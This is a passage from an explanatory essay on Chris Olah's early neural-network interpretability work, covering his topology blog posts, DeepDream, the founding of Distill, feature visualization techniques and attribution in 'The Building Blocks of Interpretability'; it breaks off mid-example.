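# Chris Olah's Early Interpretability Work: The Blog, Feature Visualization, Building Blocks and Activation Atlas

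## Olah's blog and DeepDream: first attempts to see inside a network, 2014 to 2015

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine-learning researcher, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a pioneer of neural network interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. He left the University of Toronto without a degree and in 2012 took up a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for young people with their own projects. He later worked at Google and OpenAI.

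Between 2014 and 2019, Olah and a changing group of collaborators, many of them at Google, developed ways to see what an image-recognising network has learned. They published their results as illustrated and often interactive essays, at first on Olah's blog and later in Distill, an online journal he co-edited. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he described the gap in knowledge that motivated this work. Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that classifies images or translates text, so people train networks to do these things without knowing how the networks do them.

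### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a guess at what it shows. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers for the next. Each layer is made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function, called the activation function, to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it fires on that input.

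In an image network, each small detector, called a channel, runs across the whole picture and produces one activation at every position. Strictly, a neuron is one channel at one position, though in the essays the word often means the whole channel. The activation vector is the list of all channels' activations at one position. A layer's representation is the form the data takes at that layer.

The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final step converts these scores into probabilities. Engineers show the network a huge number of labelled photographs, often from a collection called ImageNet, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the right class tends to score highest.

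### Networks small enough to draw

A layer in a working classifier has far more dimensions than anyone can picture. In his April 2014 blog post *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah therefore used networks small enough to draw. A layer with two neurons turns each data point into a pair of numbers, which he could plot as a point on a page. Readers can compare the plots from before and after the layer to see how the points moved.

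The output layer can only separate the data it receives with a straight line, so the hidden layers, those between input and output, have to bend the data until a straight line is enough. Olah animated this for two spirals. A network with four hidden layers unwound a slightly tangled pair, but another network failed on a pair with more turns.

The post focuses on layers that compute tanh(W*x* + *b*). In this formula, *x* is the list of incoming numbers, W is the matrix of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. Geometrically, W stretches and turns the data, *b* slides it, and tanh squashes it along each axis.

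Olah proved that a tanh layer with as many outputs as inputs and an invertible weight matrix W is a homeomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that is continuous in both directions. The layer can stretch and squash space, but it never cuts, breaks or folds it. The proof shows that each of the layer's three steps is a homeomorphism. Multiplying by W is continuous, and so is multiplying by its inverse. Adding the bias shifts the space, and shifting it back reverses the step. The tanh function is continuous and strictly increasing, so it has a continuous inverse on its range. A chain of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism, so a stack of these layers can't cut, break or fold space either.

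The theorem does not cover layers that use ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, because no inverse can recover the original negative values. This restriction matters because ReLU was already common in image networks.

A one-dimensional example shows what the theorem implies. Class A is the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B is the numbers from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. One hidden unit can only keep the points in order or reverse them, so A stays between the two parts of B and no single cut can separate the classes. Two hidden units are enough if one outputs 1 when *x* is above −1/2, the other outputs 1 when *x* is above 1/2, and both output 0 otherwise. Every point in A then goes to (1, 0), the left part of B goes to (0, 0), and the right part goes to (1, 1). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for A and 0 for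 B, so a straight line separates them. If the units are smooth, the original line becomes a curve that passes near these three points.

In Olah's two-dimensional example, class A is a disc of radius 1/3, and class B is a ring around it between radius 2/3 and radius 1. A network with at most two units per layer cannot classify the points perfectly, however deep it is. If every weight matrix is invertible, the ring still surrounds the disc at the last layer, so a straight line cannot separate them. If one of the matrices is not invertible, that layer flattens the plane along some direction, and points of the ring land on top of points of the disc. No later layer can separate those points. With a third unit, the network can easily separate the classes by lifting the disc out of its original plane and placing another plane between the disc and the ring.

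A two-unit network that Olah trained on this data still reached 80% accuracy. He explained that a network can score well without untangling the data, by stretching the tangled part so thin that few points fall on the wrong side. He suspected that this would be a dead end in practice, but he had no experiment to show it. The theorem rules out perfect accuracy for narrow networks, but engineers seldom need it and, as Olah noted, they can make the network wider.

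Whether real photographs pose such problems depends on the manifold hypothesis, which says that natural data lies on a thin, curved surface (a manifold) inside the much larger space of possible inputs. For example, sliding an object smoothly across a photograph traces a continuous curve through that space. Olah thought it unlikely that the surface of cat images completely surrounds the surface of dog images. He also doubted that simple links, like two rings of a chain, occur in real data, but he considered higher-dimensional versions plausible.

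The post includes one small experiment on real images. Olah trained classifiers of handwritten digits to an error of about 1%, then removed the last linear step and classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the final representation. This lowered the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When he trained networks directly for this method, the error was 4 to 5%.

### Maps of larger networks

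Like that experiment, Olah's next two essays rely on which points lie near each other. Both came out of an internship in Google's deep learning group. They use dimensionality reduction, which places points with many coordinates on a flat map so that similar points stay close. *Visualizing MNIST* (October 2014) compares the main techniques on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be treated as a single point with 784 coordinates.

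Every flat map gives something up. Principal component analysis finds the viewing angle from which the points spread out most, but a straight projection of this kind leaves the digits jumbled. Multidimensional scaling tries to keep all the distances. It starts from random positions and moves the points to reduce

C = Σ (d*ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²,

where d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between images *i* and *j* in the original space and dᵢⱼ their distance on the map. The cost never reaches zero, and distances between pixels are a poor guide in any case: in Olah's example two similar digits lay 4.53 apart and two very different ones 12.0, less than three times as far.

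The third technique, t-SNE, prioritises keeping each point near its neighbours. It revealed clusters for the digits and structure within them, such as images of 1s ordered by slant. But the map can also be misleading, as in one run where a cluster of 6s got stuck between two groups of 0s. A reader who trusted that map would have concluded that there are two kinds of 0.

*Visualizing Representations* (January 2015) applied these maps to the inside of networks. Olah took a digit classifier with a hidden layer of 100 neurons and mapped the images first as raw pixels, then as the hidden layer's activations. Different digits were mixed together in the first map and mostly separate in the second. Olah acknowledged that others had made such plots before, and he took the idea further.

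Olah extended this approach to map whole networks. Two trained networks may differ only by a rotation or in the order of their neurons, which leaves the distances between data points unchanged. So Olah described each representation by its table of distances between data points, then ran dimensionality reduction on the tables. Each dot on the resulting map stands for an entire representation, and two dots are close together when the same inputs are close together in both representations.

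He also proposed two rules for plots of this type, joking that he had three months' experience with them. A plot should let readers inspect individual points and see the whole. The usual advice to label the axes doesn't help, because the axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning. A cloud of unlabelled dots shows at best that the data is not random. Interactive graphics easily meet both rules, and the 2019 activation atlas, a map of representations, meets them with pictures.

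The most surprising result came from a translation system built by Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google. One network read an English sentence word by word and compressed it into a vector, and a second network turned the vector into French. Olah mapped the vectors of many sentences and found that a sentence's position depended largely on its first word. He offered two possible reasons. The system was about to produce the first French word when he captured the vector, and may have emphasised the information it needed for that. Or the first word may be the hardest to produce, since the system can use the preceding word to help with each later one. The map could not settle which was right because it shows which sentences have similar vectors, but not how the network uses them.

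In May 2025, Olah joined a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News about *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an article based on his 2014 post. He wrote that he had tried hard to use topology, including in the two later essays, but after a decade had not "gotten that much traction out of it". He had found it more useful to think of concepts as directions, meaning weighted combinations of channels, and of connected concepts as forming circuits.

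Another participant in *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* argued that topology might disappoint because it discards distance and scale. A classifier that ignored scale would have trouble telling a tabby cat from a tiger. Olah's own maps support this to a degree, since they depended on distances throughout, which made them more geometric than topological.

The geometric view is still in use. Olah added in the same discussion that treating concepts as directions need not conflict with the manifold hypothesis. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that predicts images of a car on a hill. The model's activations lie along a curve, and nearby points on the curve correspond to nearby positions of the car. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. This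 is stronger evidence than a map because the researchers changed the representation and checked what happened to the output.

### DeepDream

A second approach produces pictures from the network instead of dots. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented it in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog dated 18 June. Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka were software engineers at Google, and Olah was an intern there. The work did not come from DeepMind, Google's separate AI laboratory.

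This technique changes the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the opposite of what happens in training. To find out what a network has learned about bananas, one starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for "banana". One then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeats the process. This works badly unless a constraint keeps the image statistically similar to a natural photograph, for instance by making neighbouring pixels correlate.

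The procedure's images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the training photographs perhaps never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that such images could help people catch training mishaps like this. The images are good evidence that arms raise the dumbbell score. Someone would have to check the training photographs to confirm the cause, and test the network on dumbbells lying on the floor to find out whether the association matters.

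The version that became famous amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects in a photograph, with no target class. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the change makes it look more like one, the bird detectors respond more strongly on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears. Early layers respond to edges and their orientations, so amplifying them adds strokes and ornament. Later layers respond to complex things such as whole buildings or trees, so amplifying them adds objects, such as towers and pagodas on horizons and birds and insects on leaves.

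On 1 July Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released the code, under the name by which the technique is now known. The notebook that came with it, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, and is short enough to follow line by line:

1. The code shrinks the photograph three times, by a factor of 1.4 each time, and starts with the smallest version.
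2. It shifts the image at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction and runs it through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. It gives every activation a push equal to its own value, so that whatever fires most strongly gets the strongest push. Mathematically this is the gradient of half the sum of the squared activations.
4. It carries the push back to the pixels, changes them by a step of standardised size, and undoes the shift.
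5. After ten such steps it enlarges the new detail, adds it to the next larger version of the photograph, and starts again.

If one feeds the result back in with a slight zoom, over and over, the original photograph soon ceases to matter.

Mordvintsev had the initial idea. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller recounts in *DeepDream* that he wrote the first code in his Zurich flat in the early hours of 18 May 2015, when his official job was to work on filtering search results. A team at Oxford had already reconstructed photographs from the activations in hidden layers, and Mordvintsev amplified the activations instead. His first test picture, a cat, gained extra eyes and dog features. ImageNet includes 118 breeds of dog and only a few kinds of cat, Miller points out, so a dream image reflects the training data as well as the network.

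DeepDream was an imprecise scientific tool. It amplifies all the channels of a layer together, so the resulting image doesn't show what any one channel detects. Mordvintsev and colleagues said only that it gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer is. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) described these images as an early attempt, and the work that followed in Distill as the same techniques applied to individual neurons.

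### From the blog to Distill

Olah's reputation in these years rested at least as much on teaching. *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), a typical article, explains a type of network with a memory by going through a single diagram of the memory cell one part at a time. Most of his articles took 50 to 200 hours to write. He told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he was plausibly the best in the world at combining the two.

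In March 2017 Olah stopped publishing deep learning articles on the blog. On 20 March, he and Shan Carter announced *Distill*, a journal for machine-learning research with an emphasis on human understanding (Carter and Olah, 2017). Both worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, but the journal was independent, and OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research were among the collaborators on its launch. Carter and Olah argued that traditional journals could not carry interactive diagrams and that, without a venue, many good explanations did not count as academic work. They also planned prizes and a set of tools for making interactive articles. According to the announcement on Y Combinator's *Distill* page, the journal would publish original research as well as exposition.

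Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), published two days after the launch, explains the reasoning behind the journal. Olah did most of the writing and Carter the illustrations. Programmers create technical debt when they write code quickly and make it hard for others to build on. Researchers create a similar debt when they publish results without digesting or explaining them. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. In a field of N people who all try to follow one another, each person's effort grows roughly as *a* + *b*N, where *a* is the work of explaining one's own ideas and *b* the work of understanding somebody else's. Explaining ideas more carefully raises *a* but lowers *b*, and the effort saved grows with the size of the field. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved nearly 30 hours in total.

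Olah and Carter wanted "research distiller" to become a recognised role, with the same standing as theorist or experimentalist. Olah also complained that on blogs, including his own, the owner gets most of the credit no matter who did the work. Distill put the authors' names and affiliations at the top of each article, and *Research Debt* closes with a statement of who contributed what.

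## How to make a picture of what a neuron detects

DeepDream amplified every channel of a layer at once. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applied the same technique to one channel at a time. The article appeared in Distill on 7 November, and Ludwig Schubert made an appendix with pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet. According to Google Research's announcement of the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), successive layers detect edges, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally whole objects.

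Feature visualization means creating an image by optimization so that it strongly activates a chosen part of a network. The idea goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who called it activation maximization. They looked for the image

x* = arg max a(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where a(x) is the activation of a hidden unit on the image x. The fixed overall size ρ keeps the method from raising the activation just by making the pixel values larger. As in the DeepDream authors' banana example, the search starts from random pixels and repeatedly follows the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. Here the code also rescales the image after each step to keep its size at ρ.

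Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. Nine searches from random starting points mostly led to the same pattern. With 20 by 20 pixel patches, the searches no longer led to a single pattern. GoogLeNet takes much larger inputs, colour images of about 224 by 224 pixels.

### Choosing what to maximize

The first decision is which number the image should raise.

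| Objective | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | The sum of one channel's activations over all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The sum of the squares of all activations in the layer |
| Logit | The raw score for one class |
| Class probability | The score for one class after the final step, called softmax |

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. A practical reason, according to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, is that a network can have millions of neurons, but GoogLeNet has only a little over 5,000 channels in its nine main blocks.

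Optimizing an image to raise a class's probability can give a misleading picture of that class. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so a class can become more probable because the logits of other classes fall. Suppose there are two classes, each with a logit of 2 and therefore a probability of 0.50. If the optimization lowers the second class's logit to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.88, although the image contains no more evidence for it than before. ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes, so there are 999 other logits to lower.

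In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximized the logit for this reason, and they got less distinct pictures when they maximized the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better pictures from logits but were less sure why. They suggested that softmax may simply be hard to optimize through, though a standard reformulation that should make this easier didn't help.

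Optimizing logits also has a drawback, because the resulting image can include features that similar classes share. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that an image optimized for "hartebeest" will probably also activate "impala", because the two antelopes look alike. To show what distinguishes a hartebeest, the objective must take the other classes into account.

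### Why not just look at photographs?

A simpler way to find out what a channel detects is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the channel most. But these photographs can be ambiguous. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit fires on a picture of a bird on a branch, and it could be detecting the bird or the branch. If nearly every bird in the collection sits on a branch, looking at more of the photographs won't show which.

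Optimization starts from noise and changes the pixels only in ways that raise the neuron's activation. If branches don't affect the activation, the optimization has no reason to add them to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimization in this way separates the causes of a neuron's behaviour from things that merely correlate with those causes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) makes the same argument in almost the same words.

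The argument concerns what the network uses, whether or not it should. If a network has learned to treat branches as evidence of birds, a branch belongs in the picture, just as arms appeared in the DeepDream images of dumbbells. A strong response to an artificial image also does not prove that the same pattern explains the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs.

Optimization can also show things that a fixed collection of images can't, such as how an image would have to change for a second neuron to fire as well.

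### Why the first attempt gives noise

Plain gradient ascent on a network like GoogLeNet produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns, and the neuron responds to it strongly. After many steps, some of what the neuron really detects becomes visible, but the noise still dominates, and tuning the step size doesn't remove it.

Earlier work had shown that networks can respond strongly to images that mean nothing to people. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented unrecognizable images that classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had introduced adversarial examples, photographs that networks misclassify after changes people hardly notice. In one set, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

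Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand where the fine patterns come from, but they traced them partly to the network's design. Some layers move their detectors across the image several positions at a time, and others keep only one value from each small patch. When the code carries the gradient back through these layers, some pixels receive much more of it than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and each step adds a little of that pattern to the image.

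### Keeping the image natural

Most remedies restrict the image in some way, and *Feature Visualization* arranges them by strength. With no restriction, the result is adversarial noise. The strongest restriction allows only real photographs, which brings back the problem of the bird and the branch. Researchers had tried many restrictions between these two extremes.

Frequency penalties directly suppress fine detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) penalized total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. Yosinski and others blurred the image slightly after each step. Real edges are also sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so these methods weaken them along with the noise. In 2016 Tyka used a filter that smooths flat areas but preserves edges, which helps a little.

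Another option is to shift, rotate or resize the image by a small random amount before each step, as the DeepDream code already did with shifts. Fine noise tends to activate a neuron only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid, while a drawing of an eye still activates an eye detector after moving a few pixels. Even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with some control of high frequencies. They have to stay small because a detector for lines at one angle may not respond if the lines are rotated too far.

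Neither method makes the image coherent as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues observe that pictures for "bell pepper" often show several scattered pieces of pepper. The picture alone can't show why. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. Or it may have learned the shape of a whole pepper, but changing pixels one by one may make it easier to add more pieces than to assemble one vegetable.

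A learned prior, which is a model of what realistic images look like, trained on photographs, restricts the search much more. In 2016 Nguyen and others trained a network to draw an image from a code of 4,096 numbers, then optimized the code instead of the pixels. The resulting pictures had natural colours and whole objects. However, viewers can't easily tell which parts of such a picture come from the network under study and which from the model that draws it. For example, if all the birds in the training photographs were on branches, the model may add a branch even if the neuron responds only to the bird.

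### Preconditioning

Mordvintsev had dealt with the noise differently in his 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. A smoothness penalty holds back fine detail until the broad shapes catch up, which takes many steps. Mordvintsev's code instead boosts the broad shapes by splitting the gradient into bands from coarse to fine, giving each band the same strength and adding them together again. Ten steps at each of three image sizes were enough to produce a smooth, colourful picture in a few seconds on a graphics processor.

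Olah recognised that this amounts to gradient ascent in a different coordinate system, a standard technique called preconditioning. He and Mordvintsev then tried several ways of representing the image. According to the article's contribution statement, the section on this work is probably the article's biggest technical contribution.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient of the neuron's activation is (1, −0.6). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second both raise the activation, so plain gradient ascent does both and drives their values apart. Across a large image, steps like this add up to fine noise.

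The same step has a shared part, which changes both pixels equally, and a difference part, which moves them in opposite directions. The shared part is (1 − 0.6)/√2, or 0.28, and the difference part is (1 + 0.6)/√2, or 1.13, which is four times as large.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the shared part tends to be large and the difference small. Preconditioning chooses coordinates that reflect this. Suppose the code stores the difference as a separate number and multiplies it by 1/4 whenever it draws the image. Changing the stored number then has only a quarter of the effect on the activation, so its gradient falls from 1.13 to 0.28. Drawing the image multiplies that change by 1/4 again, which leaves 0.07, or 1/16 of the original difference step. The shared part is still 0.28, so it is now four times as large as the difference. In pixels, the step changes from (1,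 −0.6) to (0.25, 0.15). Both pixels get brighter, and the activation still rises.

Full-size images need many more coordinates of this kind, which the Fourier transform provides by describing an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. For two pixels, it gives exactly the shared part and the difference part. It suits photographs because neighbouring pixels are correlated in much the same way all over the image, and Fourier coordinates remove this kind of correlation. The code scales the waves so that they all have equal energy, which slows movement along the fine ones. The amounts of red, green and blue are also correlated, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training photographs and defined new, uncorrelated colour coordinates.

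Preconditioning still lets fine detail build up if the gradient consistently pushes toward it, and the best possible images are the same as before. It changes the path the search takes, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also changes which of many local peaks the search reaches. Plain gradient ascent keeps improving when it runs for exponentially more steps, which suggests that it is only slow. But preconditioning seems to reduce the noise even when all other remedies are off, which suggests that it also affects which images the search reaches.

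They found the new pictures much better but warned that a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings. In a summary for Google's research site, Olah and Schubert (2017) said it was surprising how often the pictures are limited by optimization problems that have standard solutions.

### The recipe and the Lucid library

For most of their pictures, the three authors combined preconditioning with random transformations. The code takes 2,560 steps with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it does the following:

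1. It adds a border of 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. It shifts the image at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. It resizes the image by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. It rotates the image by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. It shifts the image again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops the border, runs the image through the network, and uses the gradient to update the Fourier and colour coordinates.

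Mordvintsev wrote the code for all the experiments, and the three authors developed it into an open-source library, Lucid. One Lucid notebook repeats the article's comparison of remedies on channel 452 of layer mixed4b and shows the image after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps. Readers can run it in a browser and change the settings.

Volunteers maintained Lucid as research code, and it depended on an old version of TensorFlow, Google's framework for neural networks. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Lucid was last updated in February 2023 and is now archived. Lucent, a version for the PyTorch framework, still uses Fourier and decorrelated colour coordinates by default.

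### Several pictures of one neuron

Even a clear picture can mislead by showing only part of what a neuron detects. A dog detector should respond to a close-up of a face and to a whole dog seen from the side, but optimization usually produces one image, and different random starts often lead to similar ones. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, addressed this by sorting photographs into groups and starting the optimization from the average image of each group.

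*Feature Visualization* uses a simpler method, which Mordvintsev introduced and Olah refined. The code optimizes several images together and rewards them for differing from one another. To compare the images, it computes a table for each one, called a Gram matrix, with the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j],

where the sum runs over all positions (x, y) in a layer. An entry is large when channels *i* and *j* fire strongly in the same places. The table doesn't record where those places are, so moving the same dog to another corner hardly counts as a difference. The idea comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting one image in the style of another. The diversity term is

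C = − Σ [G(a) · G(b)] / (‖G(a)‖ ‖G(b)‖),

summed over all pairs of different images *a* and *b*, with each table written out as one long vector. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. Because of the minus sign, C rises as the images become less alike. The code maximizes C together with the activation.

Three channels from the article show what this adds:

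- **Mixed4a, unit 143.** The simple picture shows eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures have no eyes, and one has upward curves. What they share is the texture of fur.
- **Mixed5a, unit 9.** The diverse pictures show several kinds of ball. For this unit, the Lucid notebook optimizes four images at once and gives the diversity term a weight of 100.
- **Mixed4e, unit 55.** The pictures show cats and foxes, but also car bodies. Researchers now call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

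The first unit also shows how to check a picture against photographs. If the unit detects fur rather than dog heads, it should fire on similar textures wherever they occur. The photographs that activated it broadly supported the fur reading, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. It helps to include photographs that activate a unit only moderately, since the top few may show only part of what it responds to.

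Photographs also help check the diversity term, because pushing the images to differ can introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, or make them differ in unnatural ways. The pictures for the ball unit, for instance, don't cleanly separate footballs from golf and tennis balls. The authors checked informally, judging by eye whether the photographs fitted, and did not count how often a first impression turned out to be wrong.

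### Are neurons the right thing to picture?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert conceded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks, and the unit for cats, foxes and cars is one reason for doubt. The alternative is to picture directions in the space of possible activations. Each channel is one axis of that space, so it is just one direction among many, and the same method can maximize any of them. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic.

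Earlier studies disagreed about whether single neurons are special. Szegedy and colleagues collected the photographs that most activated single neurons, then did the same for random directions in activation space. For both, the photographs in each set shared visible features, and the team concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a stricter test in *Network Dissection* (2017). They used images in which people had marked concepts such as lamps, wheels and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the area where it fired most strongly overlapped sufficiently with the marked area. They then randomly rotated the 256 channels of a late layer, turning each into a mixture of the originals. A rotation loses no information, so a network that undoes it in the next step classifies exactly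 as before, but the rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

The results are compatible because people can quite easily find something in common among a handful of photographs, while the second test requires a match with a label. The second test is stricter, but it misses any concept that nobody has labelled.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons, which is consistent with both studies. They gave no rates, and they hand-picked the random directions they showed. They said they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful ones exist. Their next article, written with other colleagues, took its directions from photographs, making a picture of the whole activation vector at each position in a photograph.

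## How to read one image and map a whole layer

Feature visualization can show what a channel responds to, but not which channels fired on a particular photograph or whether they affected the network's output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which appeared in Distill on 6 March 2018, therefore combines feature visualization with other techniques to explain how GoogLeNet classifies a single photograph.

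Seven people worked on the article, and Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan wrote the text. Mordvintsev built the first demonstrations in 2015. Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added attribution, an estimate of how much each part of a network contributed to an output. Katherine Ye prototyped early interfaces for attribution by position, and Ian Johnson built a diagram of neuron groups. Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with design input from Carter, and Schubert wrote the distributed code that generated the diagrams.

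### A picture for every activation

When a photograph passes through GoogLeNet, each layer produces a block of activations shaped like a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. A middle layer has 14 by 14 positions and about 512 channels, or about 100,000 activations. Each cell of the cube is a neuron, the column of cells at one position is an activation vector, and the slice for one channel is a map of where that channel fired.

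The activation numbers mean little by themselves. In their announcement of the article, Olah and Satyanarayan said that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" doesn't help even an expert. A semantic dictionary, a term Johnson and Olah coined, pairs each activation with a picture of its channel and sorts the pairs by activation strength. For a photograph of a labrador retriever, the strongest entries include pictures that look like floppy ears, dog snouts and fur.

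The dictionary uses pictures because words would lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it. Other channels may detect things with no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

The same method can make one picture of a whole activation vector, mixing all the channels in proportion to how strongly each fired. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of small pictures. A picture doesn't show how strongly the channels fired overall, so the interface draws it larger where the activation vector is longer.

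### Which detectors mattered

The dictionary shows that a floppy-ear detector fired, but the network might have reached the same answer without it. To estimate each neuron's contribution to a class, the code multiplies two numbers:

credit = activation × gradient of the class's logit with respect to that activation.

If the ear detector has an activation of 4, and each extra unit of activation raises the labrador logit by 0.5, the detector gets a credit of 2. The credit for a whole position or channel is the sum of its neurons' credits. In the labrador example, the floppy-ear detectors supported both "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". Another interface compares two labels for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten by listing the channels that favour "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat". Pointing at a channel shows where in the photograph it fired.

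Earlier tools usually displayed attribution as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected one class. Olah and Satyanarayan objected that a pixel means little apart from its neighbours and is far from a concept like "labrador". With attribution to hidden layers, a user can ask whether the floppy ear at a certain position mattered, and which channels in an earlier layer helped to detect it. The pooling layers that contribute to the checkerboard patterns in feature visualization also make the position maps noisy. To correct this, the code shares the gradient among the inputs in each patch in proportion to their activations, instead of sending all of it to the largest value.

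The rule assumes that an activation's effect stays the same down to zero, which can be badly wrong. Suppose an output is the smaller of two inputs, 3 and 5. A slight increase in the 3 raises the output by the same amount, so its gradient is 1 and its credit is 3. A slight increase in the 5 changes nothing, so its credit is 0. Yet setting either input to 0 would bring the output to 0.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) found that several more elaborate methods also give all the credit to the smaller input in this case. Their own rule gives each input half the credit, or 1.5. They also described an opposite failure, in which the output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, a small change in either has no effect on the output, so neither gets any credit, even though the output would be 0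 without them.

With inputs of 3 and 5, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are raised. If both start at 0, raising the first to 3 has no effect, and then raising the second to 5 lifts the output to 3, so the second input appears responsible for the whole output. If the second is raised before the first, the first appears responsible instead.

Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledged this problem, which they called path dependence, but doubted that it dominated their results. The mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so the rule works well there. Across longer distances, they had found credit between high-level features and the output much more consistent than credit to the input pixels, but they gave no measurements to support this.

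Researchers still use the same approximation on language models, where they multiply the gradient by the change in an activation between two inputs. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared these estimates with the real effects of replacing the activation, across fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. One component of GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by the estimate. Most of the error came from non-linear steps in the rest of the network, which fits the view that the approximation is most reliable for small changes.

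Olah and Satyanarayan expected that better attribution methods could easily replace theirs and improve the interfaces. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its credits add up to the change in the output, and linear if its credits for a sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, after which simply running the model on many changed inputs may work better.

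### From thousands of neurons to a few groups

Even one photograph produces far too many credits to read. Summing them by position mixes together everything the network detected there, and summing them by channel discards where the channel fired. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" therefore uses non-negative matrix factorization to find groups of neurons that tend to fire together.

The code first flattens the cube into a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is as close as possible to A:

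A ≈ UW.

Each row of W describes a group as a fixed mixture of channels, and the matching column of U gives the group's strength at each position. Here is a tiny invented example:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tip of the ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

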